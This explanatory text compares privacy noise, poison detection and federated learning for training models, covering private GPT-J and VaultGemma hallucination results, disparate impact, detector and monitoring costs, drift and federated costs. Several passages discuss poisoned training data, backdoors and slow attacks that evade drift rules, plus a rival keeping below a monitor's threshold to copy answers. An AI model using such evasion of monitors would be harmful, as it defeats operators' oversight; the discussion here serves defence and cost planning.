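A private model may write fluently and still get more facts wrong. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI and 231 on science, all newer than GPT-J's original training data. The researchers then had the model write an article from each title, and used another language model to measure the share of its claims that the real article supported.

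| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-J, no fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning without noise raised the share of supported claims by 4 to 5 percentage points. At ε = 16, the model kept about a fifth of that gain on AI articles and less than two fifths on science articles. At ε = 8, it did no better on AI articles than without fine-tuning. These differences are small, and the one between ε = 16 and no noise on AI articles could be due to chance.

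Five computer science students also checked a sample of the AI articles. In the better articles, they found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the claims by the model with ε = 16. The students often disagreed with the automatic checker, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but both checks showed a loss.

Developers could easily miss the problem because private language models are often judged by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On the science articles, the private model often had lower (better) perplexity than the ordinary one, even though the articles it wrote contained fewer correct facts.

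Ramesh and colleagues traced the errors to how the model chooses its next token. Noise spreads the probability over more tokens, which makes wrong continuations more likely. It hardly affected the knowledge GPT-J had before fine-tuning.

The same test allows a fairer comparison between VaultGemma and Gemma 2, which learned from the same mixture of data, although Gemma 2 has twice as many parameters. On the science articles, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 even though it had probably trained on those articles, which Wikipedia's editors created after 2020, too late for GPT-2's training data.

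### Rare facts and rare groups

Some of this forgetting is deliberate. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, because its answers must be about as likely as if it had never trained on that sequence. The guarantee applies equally to private facts, such as a patient's diagnosis, and harmless ones, such as the date of an obscure battle.

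But noise also suppresses facts that don't need to be hidden to meet the privacy guarantee. Ramesh and colleagues invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned a fact that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and at ε = 13 or below the model did not learn even facts that frequent. The exact thresholds are uncertain because there were only five facts at each frequency. They also depend on the amount of data, since a larger dataset allows larger batches and so less noise for the same ε.

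Groups of people with few records are at a similar disadvantage. Suppose a hospital's batch contains 990 adults and 10 children, with the same clipping limit of 5 and σ of 1 as in the earlier example. The model already predicts the adults' stays well, so their gradients are short and clipping doesn't change them. It predicts the children's stays badly, so each child's gradient has a length of 50, which clipping reduces to 5. If the children's gradients all point the same way, their combined correction to the model falls from 500 to 50. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 5, so the correction from ten children is still visible, but the correction from one child would be no larger than typical noise.

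Clipping treated the false 90-day record the same way. DP-SGD cannot tell a false record from an accurate but unusual one, so it limits the influence of both on the model.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov measured this effect in a model that classified faces by gender. The model was less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and training with DP-SGD widened the gap.

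Later results are more mixed. Hansen and colleagues reported in 2024 that private training widened the gaps between groups under ordinary methods, but narrowed them when the training was also designed to improve results for the worst-served group. In 2023, Berrada and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on medical images and found that performance varied no more between demographic groups in the private versions than in the ordinary ones. Pretraining probably helps because the model has less to learn from the few examples of each group. A developer still has to measure accuracy for each group separately, since an average over 990 adults and 10 children barely reflects accuracy for the children.

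### Whether to add noise only in fine-tuning

The easiest way to avoid most of these losses is to start from a model trained on public text without noise, and add noise only when fine-tuning on sensitive records. Results from Noor and colleagues suggest that the gain depends heavily on the task. At ε = 5, Gemma-3, which was pretrained without noise, scored 72.4% on the sentence pairs, while VaultGemma, which had noise at both stages, scored 36.7%, barely better than guessing. On news topics the gap was less than 3 points. The two models also differ in other ways, so noise in pretraining may not explain all of the difference in scores.

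Tramèr and colleagues object that text on the public web can be sensitive too. A person may have posted their phone number years ago for one purpose, or someone else may have posted it without asking. If a developer calls the finished model private, the owner of that number may believe the guarantee covers it. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues share this concern, and point out that private fine-tuning does not erase anything a model has already memorised and that anyone who downloads an open model can search it for such text.

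Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the accuracy gain carries over to truly sensitive data. Web text may contain much of what a public test measures but few hospital notes. The news and sentence-pair datasets had been public for years before the Gemma models existed, so the models may have been pretrained on similar material. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this overlap by using articles newer than GPT-J's training data, and the model learned very little from private fine-tuning on them.

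Adding noise in pretraining can protect less than it seems to. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers single sequences, so it gives little protection to a phone number that appears on many websites.

A hospital's choice depends on what it has promised patients. If it has promised that a model will not reveal their records, it can keep that promise by privately fine-tuning a public model, provided the privacy unit covers everything the hospital holds about one patient. Private fine-tuning does not protect the people whose writing the original developer collected from the web, so the hospital should not describe the whole model as private.

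## What detection and federated learning cost to run

A developer pays for noise once, during training, but pays for detection for as long as the model is in use. Detection and federated learning also take a lot of people's time.

### What a detector costs

A filter deletes clean records along with poisoned ones. That hardly affected average accuracy in the CIFAR-10 tests by Tran and colleagues, but accuracy can fall further for a small group. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, 50 of them from patients with a rare disease, and its filter deletes the most unusual 1%. If 40 of the 100 deleted records come from those patients, the model has only 10 left to learn the disease from. Even if it then misdiagnosed every patient with the disease, its overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point.

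Spectral signatures and activation clustering can roughly double the computing needed for training, because the developer trains one model to filter the data and another on what is left. For a large language model, a smaller model could do the filtering. By the standard estimate, training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running a model without training it takes 2. Training a 1-billion-parameter filter on the data for a 13-billion-parameter model, then scoring every document with it, would add about 10% to the computing needed to train the large model. Both methods would also need adapting to unlabelled text.

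The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend cleaning the data before every training or fine-tuning run, so a developer who updates a model every week would need to budget for weekly cleaning.

Checks on a model in use add computing to each query. If STRIP blends an image with ten others, the model makes eleven predictions instead of one. The operator can run them at the same time, so the user may hardly notice a delay, but they still take eleven times as much computing. A detector that reads activations the language model has already computed adds very little. A separate checking model with 1 billion parameters, reading the same tokens as a 50-billion-parameter chatbot, adds about 2% to the computing but can add a much larger delay. If it has to approve a complete answer that takes 20 seconds to write, the user waits 20 seconds for the first word. Checking the answer after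 the user has seen it avoids the wait but lets the first bad answer through.

People also have to review the alerts. A developer can delete flagged training documents unread, but blocking paying customers takes more care. Suppose a service has 200,000 accounts and its monitor flags 0.1% of them each day. If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each of the 200 alerts, reviewing them takes 50 hours a day, or about six full-time staff. A higher threshold that flags only 0.01% would cut the work to 5 hours, but a rival who stays just below it could copy more answers through each account. Grouping similar alerts, as activation clustering does, also saves time.

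### When ordinary change sets off an alarm

Data drift is a gradual change in the data a model receives, away from the data it learned from, and it can cause false alarms. The hospital's filter for long stays has a cutoff of 15 days, based on an average stay of 6 days and a standard deviation of 3. If stays follow a bell curve, about one genuine stay in 740 exceeds the cutoff. If the hospital starts to treat older patients and the average rises to 8 days, about one in 100 does, so the filter raises about seven times as many false alarms.

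The agencies' rule of thumb is that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. They assume that attackers often want a large effect quickly. But several of the harmless causes they list can also be abrupt. Another department may switch a measurement from miles to kilometres. A merger may change which employees open which files, and a security model may flag that as an intrusion. If the hospital began recording stays in hours instead of days, the average would jump from 6 to 144 overnight.

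The rule can also miss slow attacks and backdoors. The speed of a change therefore helps engineers decide which alarm to investigate first, but it is a poor guide to what caused the change. A signed log of changes is better evidence of the cause. If the jump to 144 coincides with a recorded software update, an engineer can explain it in minutes.

Operators correct drift by retraining on recent data, which gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, describe drift in an Apple model that guesses which app a user wants when they ask the virtual assistant for something such as music. With the old model, trained on older data on Apple's servers, the assistant opened the right app without asking in 89.18% of requests. A new model, trained by federated learning on recent data, raised this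 to 89.86%. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to changes in users' behaviour. A monitor sensitive enough to catch an attack that lowers this rate by 0.7 points would also have raised an alarm about this drift.

### How much accuracy federated learning loses

Federated learning works worst when clients hold different kinds of data. Researchers simulate this by dividing a dataset among clients, using a number called α to set how similar their shares are. With α = 0.1, each client gets mostly examples of a few classes, and with α = 100, all clients get nearly the same mix.

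*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, lists CIFAR-10 accuracies of about 76% when α is 0.1 or less and about 85% when the data are nearly even, in what appear to be similar tests. But *Prediction-space knowledge markets for communication-efficient federated learning on multimedia tasks* (2025) reports only about 36% for federated averaging on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, so the choice of network and training settings evidently matters a great deal too.

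Three other papers directly compare federated and pooled training. *FedXCrop* (2026) identifies crop diseases from photographs. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) uses five small datasets, each divided among five clients, and *Med-MMFL* (2026) is a set of medical tests. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Data | How uneven | Loss compared with pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| Crop photographs | Even | 0.6 |
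| Crop photographs | Very uneven (α = 0.1) | 1.6 |
| Ionosphere | Moderately uneven (α = 1) | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | Moderately uneven | 1.8 |
| German credit | Moderately uneven | 3.1 |
| Wine quality | Moderately uneven | 4.1 |
| Sonar | Moderately uneven | 10.3 |
| Most of the medical datasets | Varied | Usually under 1.5 |
| Chest X-rays | Varied | Nearly 7 |

Federated training did better than pooled training on some of the medical tests. But as with filters, averages can hide the worst losses. With very uneven crop data, the model missed some diseases more often than before. For the sonar and credit data, the gap was larger on a score that weights rare and common classes equally.

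Apple's simulations also added privacy noise, at ε = 2. Ji and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.856 with pooled data and no noise, 0.852 with 10,000 devices per round and 0.83 with 1,000. A company with many devices can therefore nearly match the accuracy of pooled data without noise.

Schoenpflug, Bagan Benavides and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating real-world challenges*, trained models on microscope slides of melanoma, a skin cancer, at three sites in Switzerland and the United States. When they divided one set of slides evenly, federated training scored 0.806 for outlining tumours, compared with 0.816 for pooled training, but was slightly better at finding immune cells. They then gave each site slides from a different source. The shared tumour model did best across all the sites, but on one site's own slides it scored 0.11 lower than the model trained there alone.

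### Sending the model back and forth

A model with 1 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 GB, so each client transfers 2 GB each way in every round. Three hospitals that train for 150 rounds would transfer 1,800 GB. At 1 gigabit per second, each transfer takes 16 seconds, which hardly matters if a round lasts hours. A phone that uploads at 10 megabits per second would need about 27 minutes to send the model. With 5,000 phones per round and 500 rounds, the total comes to 10 million GB.

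Clients can send much less if they freeze the model and train only an adapter. LoRA, a common kind, leaves a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of parameters unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, of 2,048 × 8 and 8 × 2,048, whose product is added to the original. The client trains and sends 32,768 parameters instead of about 4.2 million, or 128 times fewer. If the whole model consists of such matrices, each transfer shrinks from 2 GB to about 16 MB, and the phone's upload takes 13 seconds. Each client still has to download the full model once. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) halves the remaining traffic by sharing only part of each adapter.

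Adapters may need more rounds, however. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares adapters with full training on three models that control robots. On the smallest, with 450 million parameters, the adapter took 160 rounds to reach a success rate that full training had passed by round 60, and it finished 20% behind. On the model with the strongest pretraining, the adapter caught up by round 100. Even with the extra rounds, adapters send far less data, since 160 uploads of 16 MB total 2.6 GB, while 60 uploads of 2 GB total 120 GB. The lower success rate is therefore a more serious drawback than the slower learning.

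Even with adapters, a phone has to store and run the whole model, so a large model is still too big for it. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, put the practical limit for training on phones at about 10 to 20 million parameters. They expected adapters to raise that limit, but not to billions.

### Keeping the clients running

Daly and colleagues, who work on Google's system, call federated learning on phones "often possible but seldom easy". Phones differ in speed, connection and software version, and some drop out of every round. The server therefore invites more phones than it needs, and the round fails if too few finish. If it needs 500 phones and invites 540, a 5% dropout rate leaves about 513 and the round succeeds. If a software change raises the dropout rate to 9%, only about 491 finish and most rounds fail. Some rounds fail even when nothing is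 wrong, which makes real faults harder to find.

Secure aggregation makes phones wait for one another more often, and a waiting phone is more likely to drop out. It also requires more computation. In the original protocol, each pair of clients shares a mask for every parameter, so 1,000 clients form 499,500 pairs and each client generates 999 masks per parameter. Google has since used a more efficient version for models with millions of parameters and thousands of phones per round. Masking can also make messages larger. If clients send 4-byte masked numbers instead of 2-byte plain ones, each upload for a billion-parameter model grows from 2 GB to 4 GB.

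Three hospitals form only three pairs, so computing is much less of a problem for them. But the masks hide accidental errors as well as attacks, so the engineers cannot tell which hospital's software is sending faulty updates.

Training rounds between institutions fail for other reasons. *Real-world federated learning in radiology* (Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model at six German university hospitals to outline lung disease on CT scans. Early runs often failed, for reasons that included nightly backups and mismatched graphics drivers. When one hospital stopped, the others' machines sat idle. The engineers had no remote access to the servers, so they debugged them in long video calls with each hospital's IT staff. They rate these calls as the least effective of their solutions.

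They also had trouble with labels, because three hospitals had outlined the disease by hand and the other three had corrected outlines drawn by a program. The team noticed the difference by counting the separate patches in each hospital's outlines. Adding more hospitals sometimes made the model worse. *Towards generalizable Federated Learning in medical imaging*, a case study on breast scans, warns that differences that do not bother a radiologist can mislead a model, and recommends common rules for collecting and labelling scans.

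Apple's engineers could not look at the data on users' phones, so they took their labels from users' feedback on which app they wanted. Before training, the engineers ran a private count of how many devices held at least one usable example.

Unequal hardware slows federated learning because each round lasts until the slowest client finishes. In the melanoma project, one site had a graphics processor with 40 GB of memory and another had one with 12 GB. Schoenpflug and colleagues tried to save time by having clients make fewer passes through their data in each round.

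| Passes per round | Tumour outlines | Training time | Cell detection | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 4 days | 0.67 | 0.7 days |
| 5 | 0.67 | 10.3 days | 0.71 | 2.8 days |
| 20 | 0.75 | 25.2 days | 0.71 | 5.7 days |

For cell detection, five passes worked as well as twenty and took half the time. For tumour outlines, the team had to either accept a poor model or wait more than three weeks. They had already spent several weeks finding suitable hardware and deciding where to place it in each institution's network.

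Agreements between institutions can take longer than the technical work. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, describe a three-year project with nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. Work that one engineer could do in a centralised system took several teams, and firewall settings alone took weeks. The partners spent months on a common model and a code of conduct. Peltonen and Chomutare say that most of the budget for such a project needs to go to coordination, governance and helping specialists understand one another, though they give no amounts. They add that comparisons of accuracy leave out these costs. Few published studies could measure them, because only 13% reported real clinical use, according to the systematic review *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*.

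### A hospital and a large developer

Noise injection burdens a hospital with few records more than a large developer, but detection is easier for the hospital. A program can filter 10,000 records quickly, and a doctor who spends five minutes on each of 100 flagged records will finish in just over eight hours. A large developer cannot have people read every flagged document and needs a permanent team to handle account alerts, but it can spread the cost over millions of customers.

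Federated learning is harder for a small hospital, which needs suitable hardware, staff to maintain it and legal advice. Peltonen and Chomutare warn that well-funded institutions may come to dominate, and suggest letting smaller partners take on only some of the tasks. A simpler option is for each hospital to train its own model and the group to average the models' predictions. Bujotzek and colleagues found that this worked better than using a single hospital's model, though federated training did better still in most comparisons. With averaging, the hospitals would exchange finished models once, instead of exchanging models after each of 1,000 rounds, but every hospital that received a model could search it for leaked data.

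A large developer has the engineers to run federated learning on phones, but phones limit the size of the model. Daly and colleagues propose that phones encrypt their data and upload it to sealed hardware on a server. The hardware would do the training and release only a model with a differential privacy guarantee. This would allow much larger models, but the records would leave the phone.
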